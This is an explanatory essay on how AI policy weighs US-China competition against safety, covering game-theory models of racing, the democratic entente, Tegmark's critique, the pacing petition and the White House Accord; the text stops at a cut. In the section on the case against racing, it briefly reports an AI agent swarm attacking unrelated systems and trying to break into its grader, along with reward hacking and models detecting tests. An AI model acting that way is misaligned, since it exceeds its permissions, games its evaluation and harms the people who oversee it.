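# Strategies that try to reconcile national competition with AI safety

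## Two dangers that pull AI policy in opposite directions

Nearly all the companies that build the most capable AI are American or Chinese, and many politicians and executives in Washington describe the two countries as rivals in a race. Two fears drive the argument over how fast to run it. The first is authoritarian dominance, in which an authoritarian state, in most accounts China, uses advanced AI to gain lasting military or political supremacy. The second is that people will lose control of a misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The first fear alone would lead a government to build faster, and the second alone would lead it to slow down. Most people in the debate worry about both. For example, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI could simply leave it to authoritarian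 powers, while building it too fast is reckless.

Frontier AI means the most capable general models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and superintelligence would far exceed human ability at nearly all of them. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. In official US usage, "Super Intelligence" can therefore mean AI of any kind, but the arguments about racing concern superintelligence in the older, narrower sense defined above.

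### How AI became a race

American alarm about Chinese AI dates from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, technology companies soon found the rivalry useful. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting American work on facial recognition would leave the US behind Chinese competitors. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, urged a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter limits on sales of chipmaking equipment.

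In October 2022, the Biden administration introduced sweeping export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Chips were an obvious target because they supply most of the world's compute, the processing power developers need to train and run AI models. Researchers had first discussed restricting compute as a way to prevent misuse by anyone. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how that idea narrowed, within a year or two, into a policy against one country.

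After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, a more dramatic version took hold among Biden's officials, who believed that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give a lasting advantage to whoever had it first. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner put that case to a wide audience in his essay *Situational Awareness*, and a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched recent American ones, and calls to race harder followed. The Trump administration opened its 2025 AI Action Plan by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. By then, though, some officials defined winning differently. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, wanted the world to run on American technology, a goal that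 depends more on winning customers than on reaching superintelligence first.

It is doubtful that China is running the same race. Transformer points out that the government's main AI strategy does not mention AGI, that its latest five-year plan mentions only exploring paths towards it, and that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise compute. But the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Published plans are weak evidence of what a government would do if it came to believe superintelligence was near. The lack of a central build-up of compute is stronger evidence, because one that large would be hard to hide.

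### The case against slowing down

Hawks in this debate argue that the United States should press ahead because the first country to build smarter-than-human AI could dominate the world order, perhaps permanently. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) rejects that conclusion but summarises the hawks' view of the stakes, in which the loser faces subordination at best and destruction in a one-sided war at worst.

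Much of this depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI. A country's lead is the time a follower would need to reach its present capability. In an ordinary industry, a lead of a few months brings a little extra market share. If AI speeds up its own progress, the same lead might mean that one state has superintelligence and the other does not. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that this process had begun across the industry and that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer.

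The military part of the case is more contested. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if it brought a sudden leap in capability, since rivals could match or interrupt a gradual one, and only if it could defeat nuclear deterrence. Some analysts imagine an AI that locates every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or a missile defence that lets nothing through. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could frustrate even a superintelligence.

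Hawks argue that a democracy should not stop while its rival continues if there is even a fair chance that the loser never recovers. This view has support at the top of the American government. A day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted the need for some guardrails but told reporters that losing the edge to China would be a national security threat, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

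### The case against racing

Safety advocates answer that a race takes away time that developers need to make AI controllable. Developers train many systems by rewarding behaviour that stands in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Even when a system behaves well in training, its developers know little about why, and frontier models can often detect when they are being tested. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that power, resources and survival help with almost any goal, so a misaligned superintelligence could do enormous harm without being hostile to people.

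Amodei gives the example of a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the software platform Hugging Face. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but he fears what a more capable swarm with the same faults could do.

Competition makes AI harder to control. It shifts money and staff from control research to capability research, and it tempts governments to take quicker, riskier approaches. If recursive self-improvement begins, a control method that works on one generation of AI may fail on the next before anyone has time to replace it.

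Katzke and Futerman start from the hawks' premise that superintelligence could overwhelm the armed forces of a great power. They argue that if this is true, a superintelligence outside human control could also overwhelm the country that built it, so winning the race would not protect that country. They take no position on how likely this is, and experts disagree widely. The argument requires only a chance large enough for a self-interested government to care about.

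### Why two countries may race when neither wants to

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, shows how two governments can end up racing even though both would prefer that neither did. Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to race or hold back. Each would most like to race alone and so win. Its second choice is that both hold back, its third is that both race, and its last is that it holds back while the other wins. Payoffs run from 4 for the first choice to 1 for the last, and each pair lists A's payoff first.

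| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 2, although joint restraint would have given each 3, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. A mutual promise does not solve it, because each side gains by breaking the promise even if it is sure the other will keep it.

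In a security dilemma, one state's defensive steps look threatening to another, which responds in kind, so tensions can rise even if neither is aggressive. American officials present the chip controls as protection, but China has retaliated by banning exports of critical minerals and rare earths. Each measure gives the other side a new reason for suspicion.

### When the winner expects to lose control

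The table leaves out the safety advocates' main point, that an uncontrolled system harms everyone. To include it, suppose that if either country races, a catastrophe occurs with probability q and each country loses D, whoever caused it. The payoff for joint restraint stays at 3, and every other payoff falls by q × D. If q is 15% and D is 20 on the table's scale, that reduction is 3.

| | B holds back | B races |
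|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | −2, 1 |
| A races | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B holds back, A now prefers to hold back too, because 3 is better than 1. If B races, A still prefers to race, because −1 is better than −2. Staying out would not protect A from the catastrophe, and A would also lose to B. The game has two stable outcomes, joint restraint and a joint race, and both countries prefer joint restraint. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma. The game takes this form once q × D exceeds 1, which is how much more a country gains, before counting the risk, from winning alone than from joint restraint.

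Confidence that B will hold back matters to A in the assurance game, but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where A does better by racing even if it is certain that B will hold back. With these payoffs, A should hold back in the assurance game if it thinks the chance that B will do so is better than one in three. The general threshold is 1 ÷ (q × D), so a country needs less trust when the expected catastrophe is worse. In Katzke and Futerman's own illustration, the payoffs are 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a joint race and 0 for holding back alone, and a chance better than one in nine is enough.

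Formal models use the same asymmetry: one country collects the prize, but everyone bears the disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the leader's payoff, when the winner takes everything, as πV − (1 − π)D − I, where π is the probability that the AI is aligned, V the value of winning, D the loss from a global catastrophe and I the investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing. It varies the gap between the states, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the AI and the uncertainty over whether anyone can build superintelligence. Both states race when the harm from losing control is small, and both pause, even without an agreement, when it is very large. Intermediate levels of harm produce the assurance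 game and also a lopsided case in which the leader pauses for fear of catastrophe, while the follower continues because it sees a chance to overtake and fears catastrophe less.

When two rivals are nearly level, a truce between them is more valuable, but cheating on it is also more tempting. Goldstein and Salib imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner with half a mile left and an opponent still at the start should run, but two runners side by side at the start should agree to cancel the race. Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to race is strongest when the two states are level. The results are compatible because Goldstein and Salib ask when a truce is worth having, while Roussel and colleagues ask when a state would break one.

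Katzke and Futerman's conclusion that the contest over superintelligence is an assurance game is too strong as a description of governments today. A government acts on the danger it perceives, and Roussel and colleagues themselves concede that the room for a pause currently looks limited. A leader who thinks loss of control is unlikely, or trusts the country's own engineers to prevent it, still faces the choice shown in the first table. One such leader is enough to cause a race, because the other country does better to race against an opponent who is certain to race, even if it would otherwise gladly hold back. Talk of a race is dangerous for the same reason, since in an assurance game a false belief that the rival is racing is enough to start one.

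### Five strategies and four cruxes

Five strategies try to address both dangers. In a democratic entente, a coalition of democracies seeks a clear AI advantage and uses it to set terms for others. Pacing slows the growth of frontier capabilities without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei proposed it in September 2026 and developed it further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) deters states from seeking AI dominance because they can expect rivals to sabotage the attempt. In a fourth strategy, rivals compete on capabilities but cooperate on safety. A conditional pause halts some AI development only when stated conditions are met, such as a matching commitment from the other side.

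The choice among them turns on four cruxes, that is, disagreements whose resolution would change which strategy a person supports.

1. Which danger is worse, misaligned AI or authoritarian dominance? The answer decides which of the two tables a government believes it is in.
2. How large is the lead, and what safety can it buy? A leader can slow down on its own for as long as its lead lasts, but this helps only if the follower cannot steal its way level and if the extra months really make AI safer.
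3. Can anyone check a slowdown? Verification means checking, with the parties' consent, that they are keeping an agreement. Without it, a government can hardly tell a rival that is holding back from one that is racing in secret.
4. Would the governments agree, and then comply? Washington and Beijing could have a reliable way to check a slowdown and still refuse to sign, or sign and leave once one of them thought it could win.

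## The democratic entente strategy

Amodei made the best-known case for a democratic entente in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is mostly about the good AI could do. He expects AI to improve health almost by its nature but sees no strong reason why it should favour democracy or peace. It can help both sides in a conflict, and it lends itself to propaganda and surveillance. He therefore argues that democracies need the upper hand when "powerful AI" (his term for roughly what others call AGI) arrives. Otherwise, authoritarian states might overpower them, and nobody could stop those states from using AI against their own people.

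Before Amodei, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University had urged the US government to work with allies on a "democratic way of AI". Amodei took the word "entente" from RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, and wrote in a note that it was the title of a forthcoming RAND paper on roughly the same strategy. RAND does not appear to have published a paper under that title, and its later publications recommend differing strategies. For example, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend preparing to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes, rather than trying to win or slow it. The detailed case for an entente comes from Amodei and his company, which sells frontier AI and would gain from controls on its Chinese competitors.

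### From control of chips to a bargain

The strategy starts with the supply chain, because companies in a handful of democracies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. The United States cannot control that supply alone, since allies hold key parts of it, as RAND's *Japan Is a Critical Partner for U.S. in AI Competition with China* points out in Japan's case. But together these countries can decide who gets the hardware.

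The coalition then quickly trains larger models on more compute while blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It needs to do both, because denying chips to China would give the democracies little advantage if their own progress stalled, and any lead they gained through fast progress would be brief if China could buy the same hardware.

Next, the coalition turns its advantage into military superiority. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei illustrates how by imagining AI equivalent to a country of 100 million geniuses. Its owner could assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone production, weapons research and intelligence. He thinks a country without such AI, or even one three years behind, could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

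The coalition uses its military superiority to put pressure on adversaries, while offering a share in AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for their support in promoting democracy. Each country that accepts leaves the remaining adversaries more isolated. Amodei hopes that they too will eventually be better off accepting the bargain, which would require them to give up competing with the democracies but would let them receive the benefits and no longer face a stronger enemy.

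He compares the carrot to Atoms for Peace, which President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations in 1953. The United States offered other countries civilian nuclear technology in return for a promise not to turn it into weapons. This is a fair precedent for the offer to third countries, but not for a bargain with the main rival, because it did not persuade the Soviet Union to stop competing. The promises also did not always hold. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States. AI may be easier to control, because a coalition could sell access to models that run in its own data centres and cut off any customer who broke the terms, whereas nobody can switch off an exported reactor from abroad.

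If everything worked, democracies might turn even a temporary advantage into a durable one. Amodei calls the result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have no serious rival left. He hopes that AI would then also weaken authoritarian rule from within. Democracies could supply information and AI services that dictators could not block. These could give every dissident an AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. Amodei admits that this would be very difficult and would take extraordinarily wise decisions about how to balance incentives and threats.

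### How the strategy developed

Anthropic soon adopted the central idea. After an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, it listed three priorities for the next summit, the first of which was the need for democracies to lead.

Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 with *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay on AI's dangers (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). He still opposed selling chips to the Chinese Communist Party, and Quartz reports that he wanted regulation to gain time rather than freeze progress. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, his main demand was that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. The Decoder quotes him as favouring its use to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the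 inside", but he was warier of autonomous weapons because they could leave too few people with "fingers on the button".

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, estimated that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and argued that prompt action might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It called on governments to stop chip smuggling, cut off Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centres and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. It also urged them to act against distillation attacks, in which Chinese developers use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect an American model's answers and copy its abilities. The paper supported the Trump administration's effort to sell American AI around the world.

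The paper describes two versions of 2028. In one, governments have taken these steps, the lead is growing, and American AI underpins most of the world economy. In the other, they have not, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China adopts its slightly weaker AI faster across its economy and armed forces, and cheap Chinese data centres win customers across poorer countries. The second scenario illustrates how a small lead in model capability may matter little if the country behind makes better use of its AI.

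A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei described the coalition as closer to an alliance with terms of membership. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. They would use AI to defend one another, including against AI threats, spread its economic benefits, and help one another through any job losses it causes. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs. Like-minded democracies would join first, then less natural partners willing to meet the standards, and ideally the whole world.

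In 2024 Amodei described the entente without explaining how its members would keep their own AI under control. By June 2026 he wanted independent testers to examine the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. Governments could block a model that failed, and coalition members would coordinate their rules. The coalition could still build dangerous AI, but it would have a way to block its release.

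Pax Silica, an American-led group that the Trump administration announced in December 2025, shows how far practice may depart from the plan. The group coordinates supply chains for chips and the minerals they require. *Pax Silica Is a Strong Step for Securing Critical Minerals* (2025) lists nine countries, including Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates are a federation of hereditary monarchies, so their inclusion suggests that Washington cares more about a partner's place in the supply chain than about its form of government. The European Union is not a full member, and BISI's *US-Led Tech Supply Chain Alignment 'Pax Silica'* warns that tension over Greenland and unpredictable American policy could make it less willing to cooperate.

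Europe matters because the Dutch company ASML makes chipmaking machines that China cannot replace. Giambertoni (2026), in *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, supports restricting ASML's sales to China but notes that the restrictions put pressure on revenue that funds research that also benefits American AI hardware. She regards European doubts about depending on the United States as a legitimate response to an unequal relationship. An entente that needs its allies' machines would have to compensate them for cooperating, or at least stop alarming them.

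### What a clear but temporary lead would buy

Amodei wrote in 2024 that the coalition should seek a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one", but did not say how long it should last. Anthropic's figure is 12 to 24 months. With a lead that long, if American companies released a much stronger model in 2028, China would have nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In the meantime, democracies could use the model to fix weaknesses in their computer systems, deter aggression and write the rules for AI while they had the strongest position.

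A lead could also make developers more careful. Anthropic argues that in a close race, companies would release models sooner and with less safety work, while governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions than American ones. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In tests by an American government centre, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. These figures concern misuse by people and are weak evidence of whether either country could control a superintelligence.

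Anthropic expects a large lead to give the United States leverage over China, including on AI safety. Goldstein and Salib's footrace analogy suggests that a large lead would make agreement less likely, since a runner far in front has little reason to offer a truce. Both views may be right about different kinds of agreement. A large lead helps the leader extract concessions, while a close race gives both sides a reason to accept limits.

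A coalition that uses part of its lead for one of these purposes has less left for the others. If it is 18 months ahead and spends six months on extra safety work, it has only 12 months left to hold military superiority and negotiate its bargain. Amodei's later plan for slowing down would use part of the lead this way. Scaling as fast as possible protects the lead but leaves the safety work undone.

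### Tegmark's case that nobody can win

The physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, attacked the strategy in the month Amodei published it. In *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024), he calls it a "suicide race". He argues that the winner of an ordinary arms race at least ends up ahead of its rival, but that in this one both sides would suffer enormous losses as soon as either side won. He expects that an entente would make China race too and that both sides would cut corners on safety.

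Tegmark's argument depends on the prediction that developers will build AGI before they know how to control it, whenever that happens. His research group at MIT had worked on AI safety since 2017, and he thought it highly unlikely that anyone would find a solution in time if companies simply kept scaling. He argued that most of what companies called alignment trained models not to say bad things rather than not to have bad goals. He also expected the first AGI to combine a language model with long-term memory, databases and other software, and considered research on controlling such systems extremely primitive.

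He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling such a system. In his view, a company that claimed to have a secret plan would be lying, because even a company that lost the race would want the winner's AGI to be under control, and so would have reason to share its plan. But a company might keep a plan secret because it also described how to build the system, or because the company was unsure the plan would work. Still, his challenge identifies a gap in the 2024 version of the entente, under which democracies would hurry towards powerful AI with no stated plan for controlling it.

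Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", which he defines as controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. He thinks it could provide almost everything people now want from AI, including new medicines, safer roads, cleaner energy and better education. Governments would allow any tool that met national safety standards, as they do with drugs and aircraft. AGI would have to wait until its developers could give a numerical guarantee of safety. He cites the standards for jet engines (a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour) and nuclear reactors (a meltdown risk below 0.0001% per year). For systems that might escape control, the rules would cover development as well as release. He would accept a delay to AGI of a couple of decades.

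Tegmark argues that the process can start without a treaty. Neither the American government nor the Chinese Communist Party wants a company in its own country to build AI that could remove it from power, so each has a selfish reason to forbid such AI. Once both had done so, they could harmonise their standards and jointly press other countries to adopt them. In November 2024, the Future of Life Institute reported a shorter version of his argument, which is that China will not want AGI either because it is so uncontrollable.

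### Replies to Tegmark

Some of the best objections from the post's readers concern the definition of tool AI. If a tool is by definition controllable, then permitting only tools just means requiring developers to build AI safely. The rule is easy to apply to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and does little else, but much harder to apply to a general assistant that manages someone's daily affairs, which is the kind of product customers want. Tegmark replied that developers should have to prove their systems controllable, just as drug companies must prove their products safe.

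That answer assigns the burden of proof clearly, but following it would mean giving up more now than in 2024. By June 2026, according to Amodei, AI was writing most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with dangerous hacking abilities, helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Nobody can give such a model a safety guarantee like the one for a jet engine. Tegmark's standard, taken literally, would therefore forbid systems that already do much of the work he wanted tools to do. He may still be right that the danger justifies this, but his claim that tool AI would deliver nearly all the benefits looks weaker than when he made it.

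Another objection, raised by one commenter, is that a leader might rationally accept some risk of losing control of AI to avoid domination by a rival. Such a leader could enforce strict standards on consumer products while the armed forces pursued AGI in secret. To rule this out, the countries would have to trust each other to apply the standards everywhere, which brings back the need for an agreement, or both would have to believe that AGI was very likely to be uncontrollable. Several commenters doubted that AGI would be so hard to control. One who worked on alignment thought there were decent plans for controlling systems built around language models, so the race was not clearly suicidal, but did not think this justified rushing ahead.

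Warnings that AGI is very dangerous may not slow the race, because some developers believe they could build it in a sealed laboratory, study it there and decide later whether to release it. The warnings may only make these developers want to have AGI before their enemies do. They would have a reason to stop only if they expected to lose control even inside the laboratory.

A commenter, Akash, asked Tegmark when he would favour an entente. Akash preferred international coordination but imagined strong evidence that China had refused it and was heading for AGI with much worse safety plans than America's, so that the United States had to either try to get there first or hope that China changed course. Tegmark named no circumstances in which he would choose the entente. He answered that it was a mistake to think either country would abstain from building AGI only because of an agreement, since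 each had its own reasons not to build it. Another commenter suspected that Amodei considered permanent authoritarianism much more likely than an AI catastrophe. Tegmark replied that even for someone with that view, building AGI would be crazy without a convincing plan to control it.

This avoids Akash's question, which was about a Chinese government that had misjudged its interests and was racing anyway. In the second table of the previous section, the United States does better by racing if China is certain to race, because the chance of catastrophe is the same with one racer as with two. Tegmark's refusal makes sense if a second racer increases the danger, for example because each side then cuts more corners. In that table, joining a race instead of conceding it adds 1 point and a catastrophe subtracts 20, so joining is a mistake if it raises the probability of catastrophe by more than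 5 percentage points. Tegmark plainly believes it would, while a supporter of the entente might believe that a careful democratic racer lowers the probability by finishing before a careless one.

### Whether the strategy provokes the race it fears

The entente looks defensive to its members, but its published aims include gaining military superiority, isolating adversaries and weakening their governments from inside. Chinese leaders who took these aims seriously would conclude that they could lose power if China came second in AI. Outsiders may also reject the coalition's good opinion of itself. A writer in the American magazine Current Affairs calls the division into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic" and points out that the United States had just invaded a sovereign country.

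In the assurance game with the payoffs used earlier, country B should hold back if it sees a better than one in three chance that A will do the same. If B's leaders believed that a victorious A would try to overthrow them, their payoff for holding back while A races might fall from −2 to −4, and they would then need a better than three in five chance. The carrot has the opposite effect. If a generous settlement raised that payoff from −2 to −1, B should hold back if it saw any chance at all that A would do so. An entente is therefore less provocative the more its rivals believe it will offer the carrot, and each threat to their survival makes them less likely to believe that.

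Anthropic's partial answer is that China launched its main programmes to build a domestic chip industry years before the American export controls, so the controls cannot have caused that effort. But the entente's critics fear a contest over AGI in particular, and the evidence that Beijing has entered one is weak. A coalition that announces its intention to win could give Beijing a reason to enter, although if Beijing is already competing, restraint by the democracies would not end the contest. One of Tegmark's readers asked whether there was any reason to think China would hold back if the West did, and the only reason Tegmark has is his belief that holding back is in China's own interest.

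Supporters can also argue that a large enough lead would discourage the follower from racing. Roussel and colleagues' finding that evenly matched rivals are the most tempted to race gives this argument some support. But a lead of 12 to 24 months that both sides know is temporary might produce the same model's lopsided case, where the follower keeps racing in the hope of overtaking. The strategy is probably most provocative while the coalition is building its lead, because the rival can see what is coming and still has time to respond with a crash programme, espionage or sabotage.

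### How a lead would become a settlement

The essayist Gwern raised the remaining problem in the title of a 2024 essay, *What Do You Do After 'Winning' an AI Arms Race?* Amodei answers that adversaries will eventually prefer to give up competing. He does not say whether they would have to surrender advanced chips, frontier models, military uses of AI or all of these. He also does not say who would verify this, or what would happen if they waited until the lead had shrunk and started competing again.

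The history Amodei cites gives reasons to doubt the strategy. He notes in the same essay that the final triumph of liberal democracy, which Francis Fukuyama predicted around the end of the Cold War, has not happened. He adds that American policymakers once expected free trade to liberalise China as it grew richer, and that it did not. Trade was a carrot too, so China has already accepted one without changing its political system. Even after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Russia kept a nuclear arsenal that can still threaten the countries that won the Cold War.

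The membership terms of June 2026 make a bargain with Beijing harder. In 2024 adversaries only had to stop competing with the democracies. Now a country that joins must also reject AI-powered repression, and Anthropic describes China's government as using AI to censor speech and suppress dissidents. The Communist Party would therefore have to give up some of the means by which it rules, in exchange for benefits from a coalition it has good reason to distrust. If it refuses, Amodei expects the coalition to contain and outcompete it. The coalition would then have to manage the rivalry indefinitely, and the strategy would work only while the coalition stayed ahead.

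Anthropic comes close to accepting this in its May paper, which objects to the word "race" because a race has a finish line and this competition does not. But if the competition has no end, a temporary lead cannot settle it. The coalition would have to keep renewing its lead, under the same pressure to hurry each time, or use one period of superiority to establish rules that its rivals would still obey once they caught up. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) treats a global security architecture that keeps competing powers stable as a precondition for benefiting from AI at all. The entente's proponents have described the position of strength from which democracies might negotiate such an architecture, but they have not said what it would look like.

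## Pacing inside the democratic coalition

An entente that hurries to stay ahead has little time to make its own AI safe. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" with 1,224 signatures, and the software developer Simon Willison later reported 1,324. They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. Competition discouraged any one company or country from slowing down alone, so the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

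The petition's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, supports the petition and points out that its wording let people sign even if they doubted that a slowdown was needed. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which opposes building superintelligence, thought the petition was too soft, objecting that a phrase such as "address emerging risks" could refer to today's security failures or to the end of humanity. The number of signatures is good evidence that many staff want a way to slow down, though we can infer little from it about when they would use it.

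Many signatories were senior, including Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). On the first evening, one observer counted 546 names from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, or roughly 10%, 3% and 2% of their staff as listed on LinkedIn. Elon Musk's xAI was notably absent. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the petition. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped to shape the petition's language and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down.

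In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on AI companies to go beyond those laws and coordinate with one another. They thought such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. Parekh (2026) reports in *'All Together Now' in AI* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly backed it by that night. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the industry's chips, had publicly opposed slowing down. Amodei wanted outsiders to confirm that companies had taken enough time to align and safeguard their models. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers.

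Amodei's first step is to place evaluators inside each frontier company. A team from an independent organisation such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would have roughly the same access as an employee. It would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how the company trains its models as well as how the finished models behave. Without these evaluators, a promise to slow down would be hard to trust, because most of the relevant work happens before a company releases anything. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Anthropic immediately committed to this step, asked governments to require it of other companies, and has since begun working with embedded evaluators.

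In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of the most useful kinds of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support.

The third step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, given that compliance is difficult to check. In November, Amodei restated it as coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He welcomed a new hotline through which Washington and Beijing can report AI incidents to each other. The IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the two governments use their existing dialogue on AI to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare ways to verify them.

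The plan keeps chip controls on China while seeking its cooperation, because the controls protect the lead that allows the democracies to slow down. If they traded the controls for a safety agreement that later failed, they would have neither the controls nor the agreement. Beijing has an obvious reason to see this differently, since it would have to accept both limits on its AI and a permanent disadvantage in hardware.

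### How pacing changes the entente

Pacing gives up some of the entente's speed but keeps its chip blockade. In an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, Amodei had already suggested that with a two-year lead, the United States might spend six months making its own systems safe.

The blockade matters more once the leader slows. Suppose the leader is ahead by one year of normal progress. If it drops to half speed while the follower continues at full speed, the follower catches up in two years. If export controls hold the follower to three-quarters of full speed, the leader can keep its slower pace for four years before the follower catches up. The follower might catch up sooner if it automated its research and suddenly sped up through recursive self-improvement. It might take longer if much of its progress comes from copying the leader, because it would then slow down too.

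In its May paper, Anthropic wrote that the main task was to avoid squandering America's advantage, but four months later Amodei proposed giving up part of it. He still wants democracies to reach powerful AI first, and in November he again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Pacing is therefore a more careful way to run the entente. It fills the gap Tegmark pointed out by giving the coalition a plan for making its AI safe before trying to use it, but it does not settle what the coalition would do with its lead.

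Pacing might also make the coalition look less threatening. In the assurance game, a leader that visibly slows down gives its rival a reason to do the same. The reassurance is limited, though, because a leader that slows only as much as its lead allows still intends to win.

### The White House Accord

The Trump administration responded to the companies' worries with an agreement about safety controls. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish.

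1. The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. It also makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls again.
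4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The design is sensible for catching mistakes, since each layer can find what the previous one missed. But all four concern the quality of a company's controls, and none limits how quickly it may develop AI. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

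The accord has no penalty for companies that break it. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that Amodei described it as only "a start", while David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei later wrote that the accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. That comparison is generous, because an outside auditor can assess a company's controls without working inside the company every day.

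### From voluntary steps to a law

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei set out five principles for a federal law.

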